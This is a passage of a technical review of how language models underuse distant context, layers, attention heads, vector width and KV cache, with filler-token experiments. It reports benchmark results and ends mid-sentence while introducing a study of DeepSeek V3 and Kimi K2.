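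One way to test whether a model fails to use helpful distant text is to plant text that would certainly help. Sun and colleagues copied the passage that the model was about to predict and pasted it earlier in the text. The Routing Transformer predicted the passage very well when the copy was within the last 512 tokens, but the copy didn't help when it was more than 2,000 tokens back.

The model also had to pick the true continuation of a passage from six candidates, each 128 tokens long. Giving it more than 2,000 tokens of context did not improve its choices. This is weaker evidence of a failure, because the recent text may already have contained most of the useful clues. But the model often chose obviously wrong continuations, so it had plenty of room to improve.

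Another test is to give similar text to a stronger model. Yi-6B's perplexity fell by about 5 per cent as its context grew from 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, a range in which the Routing Transformer had stopped improving. Books of this kind therefore contain some usable information that the Routing Transformer did not use. The comparison is rough, because Yi-6B has about 12 times as many parameters and the two studies used different books from the collection.

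A model can also find useful information in distant text but rely on it too little. *Short-Context Dominance* tests this with a method called TaBoo, which compares the model's probabilities given the full text with those given only the last 32 tokens. If the two differ enough, TaBoo raises the probability of every token that was at least 0.05 more probable with the full text. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, this raised Llama 3 8B's average score from 24.0 to 32.0 and Mistral 7B's from 25.7 to 35.3, without changing either model's weights.

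Boosting the favoured tokens may also make the sampling less random, which could explain some of that gain because the scores average five randomly sampled answers. The best of the five answers improved by less, from 48.8 to 53.5 for Llama 3 8B.

The evidence that predicting prose rarely requires distant text is less direct. *Short-Context Dominance* found similar distributions of minimal context lengths in Llama models with 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters. If the smallest model had been failing to use much of the helpful distant text, the larger ones should have correctly predicted more of the tokens that depend on it, which would have shifted the distribution. But all three models are small by current standards, so a frontier model might still show a shift. Most tokens in ordinary prose probably need little distant text, and the models in these studies probably also failed to use some of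 the distant text that would have helped with the rest.

### Tasks that need distant text

Long-context benchmarks reduce this ambiguity by making the answer depend on a known part of the input. In the simplest kind, the needle in a haystack, the model has to answer a question about a sentence hidden in a long text. *Lost in the Middle* (2023), an influential early paper, found that models do better when the evidence is near either end of a long prompt than when it is in the middle. Besides retrieval, RULER (2024) includes tasks in which the model has to track variables through a series of assignments, find the most frequent words, or combine facts from several passages.

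*NoLiMa* (2025) makes retrieval harder by minimising the words that the question shares with the hidden passage. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, list little shared wording among the known causes of failed retrieval. Oskin's models were also weak at retrieving a distant passage when the question described it without using its words.

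Irrelevant text seems to reduce accuracy more when a question requires several facts. In *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) gave GPT-4.1 a passage of up to 256 tokens that contained the answer, then added unrelated passages until the input reached 2,048 tokens. Accuracy fell from 63.5 to 57.0 per cent on SQuAD, where one passage is enough, and from 57.5 to 30.5 per cent on HotpotQA, where questions combine facts from several documents.

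The HotpotQA result is hard to interpret, however, because the drop may partly reflect harder guessing rather than a failure to combine facts. A single passage of 256 tokens may leave out a fact needed to answer the question. The model might then guess the answer fairly easily from that passage alone, but less easily once the added text contains other candidate answers.

### Finding the evidence but failing to use it

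Du and colleagues tested whether models still solve a problem in a long input when they can find all the information they need. They took short problems that models usually solve, put the evidence at the start and the question at the end, and filled the gap with essays. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question word for word. With about 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 problems from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, without error, but its accuracy on these problems fell by 24.2 per cent.

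The essays might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with spaces, and then masked the filler completely. With the mask, the model could attend only to the evidence and the question, as in the short version of the problem. The one remaining difference was the distance between them. At a distance of 30,000 tokens, accuracy still fell on every task:

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, no gap | Llama 3.1 8B, masked gap | Mistral 7B, no gap | Mistral 7B, masked gap |
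|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add three of 50 listed numbers | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| MMLU | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

A likely cause is that training includes few long distances between tokens, which An and colleagues had already linked to poor retrieval. But when Du and colleagues moved the evidence next to the question and put 30,000 visible spaces in front of both, accuracy still fell by as much as 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. Distance can't explain this drop, because the evidence was as close to the question as in the short version, so the extra tokens must have interfered in some other way.

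Larger commercial models from 2024 mostly lost less accuracy. With 30,000 spaces between the evidence and the question, GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K and 1 on MMLU, and still added the numbers perfectly. Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on GSM8K. The main exception was a Claude model whose MMLU score fell from 82.2 to 14.6 per cent. That is below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing, so the cause was probably something other than weaker reasoning, such as answers in the wrong format.

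Du and colleagues recovered much of the loss by having the model copy out the evidence and then solve the problem in a fresh, short prompt. When the original prompt contained about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral 7B's score on GSM8K from 35.5 to 66.7 per cent. It also improved GPT-4o's scores on two of RULER's question-answering tasks by up to 4 points. A retrieval test alone would not have revealed the problem, since Mistral could find the evidence. A low score on the long prompt would have underestimated what the model could do with the same information after copying it out.

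### Reading only the relevant parts

Belcak and colleagues tested two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol, though newer models have since overtaken both. They compared giving a model the whole of a long text in its prompt with having it work as an agent that searched the text in files and read short extracts. The agent's context was limited to between 16,000 and 48,000 tokens.

| Benchmark | Tokens of input | Opus 4.5, whole text | Opus 4.5, extracts | GPT 5.6 Sol, whole text | GPT 5.6 Sol, extracts |
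|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle in a haystack | 16,000 to 500,000 | 60.0% | 100.0% | 80.0% | 100.0% |
| RULER | 256,000 and 500,000 | 62.5% | 95.7% | 65.5% | 96.4% |
| BABILong | 64,000 to 1 million | 67.1% | 92.0% | 70.7% | 94.0% |
| AA-LCR | about 100,000 | 65.0% | 84.0% | 82.0% | 83.0% |

AA-LCR has 100 questions that require reasoning across sets of real documents, such as company reports and legal texts. GPT 5.6 Sol did almost as well with all the documents in its prompt as it did with extracts. It had more trouble with the longer synthetic texts, even though its context window holds 1.05 million tokens. The whole-text scores for Opus 4.5 are harder to interpret because some texts were longer than its 200,000-token window.

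The agents also had more chance to reason on some of the benchmarks. On AA-LCR, the models wrote fewer than 500 tokens per question when they received the whole text and about 3,000 when they worked from extracts. Opus 4.5's gain of 19 points may therefore come partly from the extra writing. Extra writing can't explain GPT 5.6 Sol's gain on RULER, because that model wrote less in total when it worked from extracts. The shorter context and the search tools probably caused that gain.

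For one question, the agent had to translate a sentence from Kalamang using a grammar of the language about a million characters long. It searched the file for a word from the sentence, found the line number, and read 36 lines around it, then more of the surrounding grammar and examples. On most of the realistic documents, the total length of such a conversation did not grow in proportion to the length of the input.

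The model reads very little of the text this way, but the search command scans all of it, so any line that matches the search can affect the answer. The agent can therefore reach the entire file, even though the short context limits how much text the model handles at once.

### Working from summaries

Agents can build up a long context even when the original task is short, because every command and its result adds to the conversation. Compaction keeps the context short by replacing the conversation with a summary. Belcak and colleagues had the model write a summary when the conversation reached a set length, then started a new conversation with only the original task and that summary. They tried limits between 8,000 and 48,000 tokens on six benchmarks covering programming, research and software tool use.

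Across all the limits, accuracy ranged from 3.7 points below the full-history result to 5.6 points above it. On four of the benchmarks, the widest and tightest limits gave these results:

| Benchmark and model | Full history | 48,000-token limit | 16,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.5 | 70.0% | 73.6% | 68.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT 5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 88.8% | 84.6% |
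| SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.5 | 66.3% | 68.0% | 64.3% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, GPT 5.6 Sol | 79.3% | 80.0% | 77.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Opus 4.5 | 47.2% | 50.6% | 48.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT 5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 88.8% | 85.4% |
| FRAMES, Opus 4.5 | 81.0% | 79.7% | 79.6% |
| FRAMES, GPT 5.6 Sol | 90.2% | 88.7% | 87.1% |

In the two SWE-bench sets, the agent must fix real software faults. In Terminal-Bench it must complete command-line tasks, and in FRAMES it must answer questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. FRAMES was the only one of the four on which every limit lowered both models' scores. Small differences on the other three may be due to chance. Terminal-Bench, for example, has only 89 tasks, so the largest gain, 5.6 points, amounts to five tasks.

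Many of the tasks were also too short to test compaction properly. With the full history, a typical conversation on SWE-bench Verified reached 32,000 tokens for Opus 4.5 and 18,000 for GPT 5.6 Sol. At the 48,000-token limit, at least half of the tasks on each of the four benchmarks finished without any summary. The 16,000-token limit is a better test, but even there a typical task needed only one or two summaries. A few tasks needed dozens, and it is hard to tell from the average accuracy how well the agents did on those.

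Several open-weight models did worse. With the 16,000-token limit, Step 3.7 Flash's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 70.0 to 56.6 per cent and Qwen 3 Coder Next's fell from 53.0 to 3.6 per cent, while Qwen 3.6 27B lost only 3.6 points. Belcak and colleagues attribute Qwen 3 Coder Next's drop mostly to its verbose output, which left too little room for useful work between summaries. Such a drop doesn't necessarily mean that the model needed the older parts of its conversation.

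Ordinary summaries tended to give equal weight to everything that had happened and to overemphasise whatever the agent had repeated. The best summaries were briefs for the remaining work, with a nearly exact copy of the task, the agent's current activity and plans, the conditions for finishing, and pointers to useful files.

In the most extreme version, the agent took a single action, updated its summary and started again. Opus 4.5 scored 70.2 per cent on SWE-bench Verified this way and 70.0 per cent with the full history. GPT 5.6 Sol fell from 84.4 per cent with the full history to 82.4 per cent. The largest context in a typical task was only 7,000 to 9,000 tokens.

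The agents in these experiments lost most of their conversation history, but the material they were working on was still available. On a programming task, for example, the files and all the changes made so far remained on disk, and the agent could open them again. The results therefore show that these models rarely need the whole history in their context at once, but not that the agents could have managed without the information in it.

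Belcak and colleagues describe a task on which summaries alone must eventually fail. An agent watches a long series of coin tosses and later has to report the result of any one of them. Each toss adds one bit of information, so a long enough series won't fit in a summary of fixed length. If the software keeps a log of the conversation, the agent can look up the toss it needs, so its answer can depend on any toss in the log even though its context stays short.

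## Unused layers, attention heads and vector width

Models also leave some of the information and capacity inside them unused. Language models often keep most of their benchmark scores after researchers remove many of their attention heads or later layers, and the vectors that connect these parts have room for far more information than a single token contains. But how much a model can lose depends heavily on the test. For example, it may still pick the right answer from a list but no longer be able to write out a solution.

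### Attention heads

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed attention heads from trained transformers. A large proportion of the heads made no significant difference to performance, and some layers worked with only one head. In translation models, they could remove much of the self-attention, which moves information within a single text. The attention between the translation and the source text depended more on having many heads.

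Later work found a few heads that matter far more than the rest, such as the retrieval heads that copy facts from distant text. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed each of the 32 heads in the last layer of Qwen3-8B in turn and tested the model on school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Most removals reduced accuracy little or not at all, but removing certain single heads lowered it by about 60 percentage points.

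The heads that Song and colleagues call reasoning heads are in the last layer, so no later layer can use their output. They can affect later steps only by changing the token that the model writes, which suggests a narrower role than the name implies. Without one of them, the model may write a wrong digit or fail to state its answer properly, even if the earlier layers still compute the right steps.

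### Short paths in residual networks

Research on removing whole layers began with image networks. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016), Veit, Wilber and Belongie deleted individual blocks from a trained 110-layer ResNet with 54 blocks. This barely changed its error on CIFAR-10, except for a modest rise when the deleted block was one that shrinks the image. Deleting any one layer from a 15-layer VGG network, which has no skip connections, reduced its accuracy to chance.

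Deleting one layer from VGG breaks every path through the network, because every path uses every layer, whereas deleting one ResNet block leaves half of the paths intact. Deleting ten blocks leaves one path in 1,024, but the error was still only about 20 per cent.

Short paths also carry most of the gradient during training. More than 95 per cent of the paths pass through 19 to 35 blocks, but the gradient along a path shrinks roughly exponentially with each block. The total gradient from paths of a given length is the number of those paths times the gradient along each one. If each block cut the gradient by three-quarters, for example, this total would peak at about 11 blocks. Veit and colleagues found that most of the gradient came from paths 10 to 34 layers deep, or about 5 to 17 blocks.

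These results don't show that the longer paths are useless. A gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes, and because the blocks are nonlinear, the output isn't literally a sum of separate paths.

### Removing layers from language models

If a run of layers in a transformer changes the residual stream only slightly, deleting those layers should do little harm. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, used this idea to choose which layers to delete. For every run of n layers, they compared the vector going in with the vector coming out:

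angular distance = arccos(cosine similarity) / π

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 0.5 if they are at right angles. The run of layers with the smallest distance was deleted, and the model could then be retrained briefly to repair the join between the remaining layers.

Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, stayed nearly flat as layers were removed, then fell abruptly to chance. The point at which they fell varied widely between models.

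| Model | Share of layers removed when MMLU collapsed |
|---|---|
| Llama-2 family | 45–55% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% |
| Phi-2 | 25% |
| Qwen family | 20% |

Men and colleagues reported a similar result in *ShortGPT* (2024). They removed up to about 28 per cent of Llama-2 7B's layers with little effect on its benchmark scores.

Other tests showed damage much sooner. Prediction loss on web text rose steadily as Gromov and colleagues removed layers. Scores on GSM8K and on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible ending to a short description, fell with any amount of pruning. A correct multiple-choice answer becomes wrong only when another option overtakes it, so if the margins are wide, the underlying probabilities can change a lot without affecting the score.

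The repair step also affects what the experiment shows, because testing a retrained model measures what the remaining layers can learn to do, which may be more than they did in the original. Gromov and colleagues retrained the pruned models on 164 or 328 million tokens. After that, deleting layers from the second-to-last one downwards worked almost as well as choosing them by distance.

### What the later layers do

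In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) examined what the later layers contribute. They studied models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families but ran most of their experiments on Llama 3.1 70B with ten GSM8K problems. The size of each layer's contribution, relative to the length of the residual stream, dropped sharply around the middle of the network and rose again only in the last few layers. Most layers before the midpoint added vectors that partly cancelled what the stream already contained, while the layers after it mostly strengthened what was there.

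To test how layers depend on one another, they ran a prompt normally and recorded the vector c(l) that each layer l added. They then ran it again with one earlier layer skipped and recorded the new vectors c′(l). The effect on layer l is

effect = |c(l) − c′(l)| / |c(l)|

Each layer's effect was measured as the largest over all positions and prompts, so a layer needed only occasionally would still show a large effect. Skipping a layer in the second half changed the work of later layers much less than skipping one in the first half, but it changed the model's predictions about as much. The later layers therefore affect the output but depend little on one another.

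In another version, they skipped a layer only up to a chosen position and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping layers in the second half of the network had almost no effect on those tokens, except for a few layers near the top. The architecture explains part of this, because later tokens can read a layer's output only through the layers above it, and the last layer has none above it. But in an 80-layer model such as Llama 3.1 70B, later tokens can read layer 41's output through any of the 39 layers above it, and the model hardly uses these connections.

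Csordás and colleagues also used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate state into a prediction by skipping the remaining layers. From around the midpoint of the network, these predictions moved quickly towards the final one. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the probabilities for the next token. Replacing the state at one position with an average state gave a similar result. In an arithmetic problem, the numbers in the question affected the answer until about the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, and very little after that.

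If a model solves a problem in stages, harder problems should need more layers. Csordás and colleagues averaged the layer numbers, weighting each by that layer's influence on later tokens, using 20 problems at each level of difficulty. The average did not rise with the difficulty of competition mathematics problems or with the number of facts that a question combined.

They also trained linear maps to predict the internal states of a 48-layer Qwen 2.5 model from those of a 28-layer one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads much the same computation over more layers. They compared only this pair of models.

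The split at the midpoint doesn't occur in every model. Qwen 3 32B made substantial use of all its layers, and began to combine information from earlier tokens only at around layer 40. Deeper models also tended to score better in a comparison of 132 open base models, even after the researchers controlled for width.

How much of its depth a model uses also depends on the measure. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, compared three measures on Qwen 2.5 models. One marks the layer where additions begin to strengthen the residual stream instead of cancelling parts of it. The other two use the logit lens. They mark where the difference between the early and final predictions falls below half its maximum, and where the top five tokens in the two first overlap by more than 30 per cent. On GSM8K, the instruction-tuned models gave these results:

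| Model size | Layers | Additions strengthen the stream | Difference halved | Top five tokens overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 75% of depth | 82% | 86% |
| 7 billion | 28 | 75% | 93% | 96% |
| 14 billion | 48 | 69% | 88% | 96% |
| 32 billion | 64 | 73% | 92% | 95% |

The share of depth used changed little with model size or task difficulty. Versions trained to write long chains of thought used no more of their depth, so Hu and colleagues attribute these models' better reasoning to longer text rather than deeper computation at each token. But the measures can give very different results. One small reasoning model used 7 per cent of its depth on GSM8K by the second measure and 86 per cent by the third. The logit lens also detects an answer only once it is in the form the output step expects, though the model may have worked it out earlier in another form.

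### Layer normalisation as a possible cause

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, attribute the weakness of later layers to layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size. Most current language models use Pre-LN, where each layer works on a normalised copy of the residual stream and adds its output to the original:

x(l + 1) = x(l) + f(LN(x(l)))

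The older Post-LN design normalises the sum after each addition. In a Pre-LN model, nothing shrinks the residual stream between layers, so it grows as the layers add to it. If σ is the typical size of the stream's entries, normalisation divides by σ, so the gradient through the layer's function f shrinks roughly as 1/σ. When σ is large, a small change at the layer's input passes through almost unchanged.

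The stream's growth rate is less certain. The paper's abstract describes the stream's variance as growing exponentially with depth, but the proof only places the growth between linear and exponential, and assumes that the states and weights are random and independent. Variance would grow linearly if, for example, each layer added an independent vector of length 1. The stream's length after l layers would then be √l, so a new addition would be a quarter of the stream's length after 16 layers and an eighth after 64. This decline is too gradual to explain by itself the sharp drop that Csordás and colleagues measured at the midpoint.

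Sun and colleagues looked for the effect in existing models by deleting one layer at a time and testing the models without retraining. On MMLU, Pre-LN models from the Qwen3, LLaMA2 and DeepSeek families lost little accuracy when the deleted layer was a late one, particularly beyond the 18th. In BERT-Large, an older Post-LN model, deleting a late layer did far more damage than deleting an early one. However, BERT-Large differs from the other models in many other ways, and the researchers tested it on a different benchmark.

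A better-controlled comparison used two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in their normalisation. The late layers mattered most in the Post-LN model, while deleting a single layer after the first usually had almost no effect on the Pre-LN model's performance. *Mix-LN* (2024) had reported the same comparison and had also named Pre-LN as the root cause. The experiment is good evidence that normalisation affects which layers matter, but both models are very small.

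Sun and colleagues propose a simple remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, which divides the normalised input of layer l by √l. In the 130-million-parameter model, this reduced the variance at the last layer from about 175 to 25, and deleting a late layer then did more harm. It also improved prediction in models of several sizes:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Perplexity, Pre-LN | Perplexity with scaling |
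|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 2.2 billion | 26.73 | 25.76 |
| 250 million | 3.9 billion | 21.92 | 20.35 |
| 350 million | 6.0 billion | 19.58 | 18.20 |
| 1 billion | 8.9 billion | 17.02 | 15.71 |

In a 7-billion-parameter model, it lowered the loss from 2.69 to 2.50. That model trained on only 20 billion tokens, or about three per parameter, so the advantage might shrink in a full-length training run.

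Better predictions don't prove that the later layers contribute more. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) applied the scaling to models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters and found no improvement in their use of depth on three diagnostics. The scaling seemed to concentrate computation in earlier layers. Models that gained layers during training used more of their depth, with or without the scaling.

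*LayerRoPE* (2026) tested much deeper models, with up to 512 layers, and tuned the learning rate separately for each method. LayerNorm Scaling, the proposed remedy, got worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary Pre-LN kept improving up to 256. Post-LN training failed at 192 layers and beyond. Pre-LN therefore seems to weaken the extra layers well before it makes them useless, and LayerNorm Scaling doesn't work at every depth. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) also finds that Pre-LN scales poorly with depth, and proposes a more stable form of Post-LN. It attributes the original Post-LN's instability to the way each layer mixes its input and output before normalising them, not to normalisation itself.

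### Tasks that need the later layers

The way researchers score a model can change which layers look important. Song and colleagues deleted single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored them on MMLU in several ways. When they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the listed answers, only the earliest layers mattered much. When the model had to generate an answer, deleting middle and late layers also substantially lowered the score.

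The losses were especially large on GSM8K, where the model writes out its working. Deleting a single layer of Qwen3-8B, such as layer 6, 23 or 35, lowered its score sharply, in the worst cases by more than 50 percentage points. By contrast, Llama-3.1-8B could still look up a value by its key almost perfectly unless the deleted layer was one of the first few.

Part of the difference may come from the length of the answer. Suppose deleting a layer gives each token a 1 in 200 chance of being wrong, and any wrong token makes the whole answer wrong. A one-token answer is still correct 99.5 per cent of the time, but a 200-token solution is correct only 37 per cent of the time. A late layer can therefore be essential for writing a long solution even if it has only a small effect on each token.

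Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, tested whether models use more layers on harder problems. The models read short family stories and named the relationship between two people in a single token. For example, if Michael has a son John, and John has a sister Elizabeth, then Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. The stories required combining 2 to 10 relationships, and the models had between about 120 million and 14 billion parameters.

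In some of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B, correct answers appeared in the logit lens several layers earlier for easier stories than for harder ones. Most smaller models showed little difference. Curth and colleagues also used activation patching to trace a single relationship through each story. In longer stories, information about that relationship generally began moving to later tokens at an earlier layer, so the models spent more layers combining information.

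This partly contradicts the finding that the depth a model uses doesn't vary with difficulty. Curth and colleagues suggest that Hu and colleagues missed the effect because they defined difficulty loosely and averaged over many tokens. The evidence from existing models is limited, but it became clearer when Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task. The models used the most depth when training could change all their weights, but these models lost their general language ability and did badly on stories longer than those in training.

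A model's middle layers can contain a correct answer that its output omits. On stories with ten relationships, the logit lens found the correct answer in Phi-4-Reasoning's middle layers up to 50 per cent of the time. The final layer gave it only 10 per cent of the time, and often predicted a blank to fill in instead. Curth and colleagues think the unfamiliar prompt format may be partly responsible.

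### How much a vector can hold

The vectors that pass between layers take up far more bits than the tokens they start from. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 128,000 takes at most 17 bits, because 2^17 is about 131,000. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits, nearly 3,900 times as many.

The KV cache is even larger, because it stores keys and values for every layer. *Stochastic KV Routing* (Filippova, Grangier and colleagues, 2026) gives its size per token for several models.

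| What is stored for one token | Size in bits |
|---|---|
| The token's number in the vocabulary | 17 |
| One 4,096-number vector | 65,536 |
| KV cache, Llama-3-8B (128 KB) | about 1 million |
| KV cache, Llama-2-7B (512 KB) | about 4.2 million |

At Llama-2-7B's rate, the cache for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* would take up about 1.4 times as much memory as the model's own weights.

Most of the space in a language model's cache can't hold new information about the text. The model calculates the whole cache from the tokens, so a cache for n tokens can't contain more information than the 17n bits needed to list them. The cache stores results that would take time to recompute. A single vector can still hold information about much more than its own token, because attention can add information from all the earlier ones. A 65,536-bit vector has room to list about 3,900 arbitrary tokens.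 Ordinary text is more predictable, so in principle the vector could encode considerably more of it.

A vector's raw size doesn't show how much a model can read from it. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025), Kuratov and colleagues measured how much text a language model could reproduce from one input vector. They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted the vector by gradient descent until the model could reproduce a passage from it. The longest passages had about 1,500 tokens. At about 3 bits per token, roughly what Yi-6B's loss on books implies, such a passage contains about 4,500 bits, or 7 per cent of the raw size of a 4,096-number vector.

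This experiment gives a minimum for how much a vector can hold in a form the model can read, but it gives little evidence of how much the model writes into a typical vector in ordinary use. Each passage needed its own search for a vector, guided by how well the model reproduced the text. In an ordinary forward pass, the model produces every vector with the same fixed weights, and training rewards it for predicting the next token, not for storing a whole passage in one place. The search can also find vectors unlike any that the model produces by itself.

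### Compressing the KV cache

If much of the cache is redundant, a model should work with less of it. Some methods discard the keys and values of tokens that seem unimportant. Wang (2026), in *How Much Cache Does Reasoning Need?*, notes that such compression reportedly cuts the cache by 80 to 90 per cent with limited losses on standard benchmarks. But in studies that Wang cites, performance fell much faster on questions that require several linked steps than on simple retrieval. A token that doesn't matter for one question may also be essential for the next, so a good score on the first doesn't show that the discarded keys and values were useless.

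Layers can also share a cache. Filippova and colleagues trained models in which each layer sometimes used its own keys and values and sometimes those of a randomly chosen earlier layer. After training, only some layers need to keep a cache, and each of the others can use the cache of the nearest layer below that has one. Keeping a cache for two layers in five, for instance, saves 60 per cent of the cache memory.

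Models trained this way coped much better with sharing caches between layers than ordinary models did, even when half to three-quarters of the layers had no cache of their own. Ordinary models lost accuracy because each layer had learned to work with its own keys and values. With the full cache, larger models fine-tuned on limited data often did as well as before, or better. Separate caches are therefore less necessary than the standard design implies.

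### How much cache multi-step reasoning needs

Wang analyses mathematically how far a cache can shrink before a model can no longer follow a chain of steps. In the problem, called pointer chasing, each of n tokens names another token, and the model must follow k links from the first. If token 1 names token 7, and token 7 names token 4, the answer after two links is 4. The model can read only s tokens at each layer, and the software may choose a different set for each layer.

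If each layer can read s tokens, the final position can receive information from at most about L × s tokens after L layers. A chain of k links requires information about all k links, so the network must have at least about k/s layers. A chain of 1,000 links requires at least 10 layers if each layer can read 100 tokens.

A second limit is the amount of information attention can carry. In a layer with H heads, each producing m numbers with p bits of precision, attention can deliver up to H × m × p bits to a position. Identifying one of n tokens takes log₂ n bits. Wang proves that the larger of the two limits applies, and conjectures that the two multiply when the cache is small.

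| Result | Status |
|---|---|
| Layers needed grow at least as fast as the larger of k/s and log₂ n / (H × m × p) | Proved |
| For small caches, they grow at least as fast as the product of these two quantities, each rounded up | Conjectured |
| A method exists that needs at most about (k/s) × log₂(2s) layers, when m × p is at least log₂ n | Proved |
| A broad class of counting arguments can't give a limit higher than about k/s when H × m × p is at least log₂ n | Proved |

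For ordinary language models, the conjecture makes no practical difference. With 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, each layer can deliver 65,536 bits, while identifying one token among 128,000 takes 17 bits. The ratio of 17 to 65,536 rounds up to 1, so the product is k/s, the number of links in the chain divided by the number of readable tokens per layer. For a 32-layer model and a chain of 1,000 links, this limit requires about 32 readable tokens per layer. A real model probably needs many more, because the proof allows ideal weights and an ideal choice of tokens.

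Wang also proves that how the software chooses tokens can matter as much as how many it keeps. One efficient method of following a chain of k links takes log₂ k stages, so 16 links take four. If the software keeps a random tenth of a very long text at each stage without looking at the links, the chance that all four stages succeed is at most about one in 10,000. If it can use what it has already found to choose the next tokens, the chance is one in ten, however many stages there are. Wang suggests that this helps explain why methods that keep heavily attended tokens do better on multi-step questions than random deletion. The proofs apply only when the software deletes tokens from the cache, not when it merges them or stores them with less precision.

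## Filler tokens and capacity that newer models have begun to use

Filler tokens are a simple way to test whether a model can use capacity that looked idle in earlier tests. Researchers place tokens that contain no information about the problem, such as dots or counting numbers, between a question and its answer. The model must answer right after them, without writing out a chain of thought.

Each filler token adds a position, and the model computes a new state there at every layer. With 100 filler tokens, a 60-layer model computes 6,000 extra states. All of these can draw on the question, and the answer can draw on any of them except those in the last layer. But the filler is the same for every question, so it can't carry a result from the last layer back to the first. Information still passes through at most 60 layers from the question to the answer, so filler doesn't materially raise opaque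 serial depth. It does add room for parallel work. For example, a model could look up two facts at different positions and add them in a later layer.

### From no benefit to a benefit

In early tests, filler tokens didn't help. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced commercial models' chains of thought with rows of dots and saw no gain over an immediate answer. *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* (Sachan, 2023) tested text such as "a b c d e" before the answer to a maths problem and found no benefit for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2.

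In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) warned against extending these results to larger models. They also showed that small transformers can learn to use filler tokens, so the architecture doesn't prevent it. But the training had to include written reasoning for the specific task, broken into steps that a model can do in parallel.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, then found gains in commercial models that had no such training. Greenblatt tested the models on 907 mostly easy competition problems and on generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations each, and either added filler that counted up to 100 or 300 or repeated the problem five or ten times. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

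| Model | Competition, filler | Competition, repeats | Arithmetic, filler | Arithmetic, repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +5.8 | +6.0 | +11.9 | +13.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +7.2 | +6.6 | −21.4 | +15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | +2.1 | +4.0 | +1.2 | +8.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | +1.1 | +4.2 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +2.2 | +1.6 | +1.3 | +0.5 |
| GPT-4o | −0.8 | −0.1 | −0.8 | −0.7 |

Changes of less than 2 points could easily be due to chance. Gemini's large drop may come from the scoring, because Greenblatt couldn't switch off that model's reasoning and counted any response that contained reasoning as wrong.

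Repeating the problem generally worked at least as well as filler, especially in weaker models. *Think Fast* (2026) also found a modest gain from repeating the question but no overall effect of filler across its benchmarks. Repetition has an advantage over dots because the causal mask prevents the early words of a problem from drawing on later ones, while every word of a second copy can draw on the whole of the first.

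A prompt that mentions extra space to think might improve answers by encouraging the model. To check, Greenblatt told Opus 4.5 that filler would follow and then left it out. Accuracy on the competition problems was 45.8 per cent, almost the same as the 45.2 per cent with neither filler nor any mention of it. Filler without an explanation raised accuracy to 50.4 per cent, so the gain came from the tokens themselves.

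Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, was the earliest model to benefit measurably from repeats, gaining 2.7 points. With so many models compared, a gain that small could be luck, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that June, gained a much clearer 5.2 points. Models therefore had this ability for about a year and a half before Greenblatt reported it.

Filler also helped with questions that require one fact to find the next, such as which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026), counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46 to 60 per cent on questions with two such steps, or hops, and from 18 to 34 per cent on questions with three. Claude Opus 4 improved from 17 to 31 per cent on two hops but only from 5 to 7 per cent on three. With four hops, every model tested was at or near chance.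 Filler may make each step more reliable, but it can't add layers for the later hops.

### What the model computes over the dots

The companies behind Claude and Gemini don't release the weights, so outside researchers can't inspect what those models do with filler. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied two large open-weight models instead, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on four tasks:

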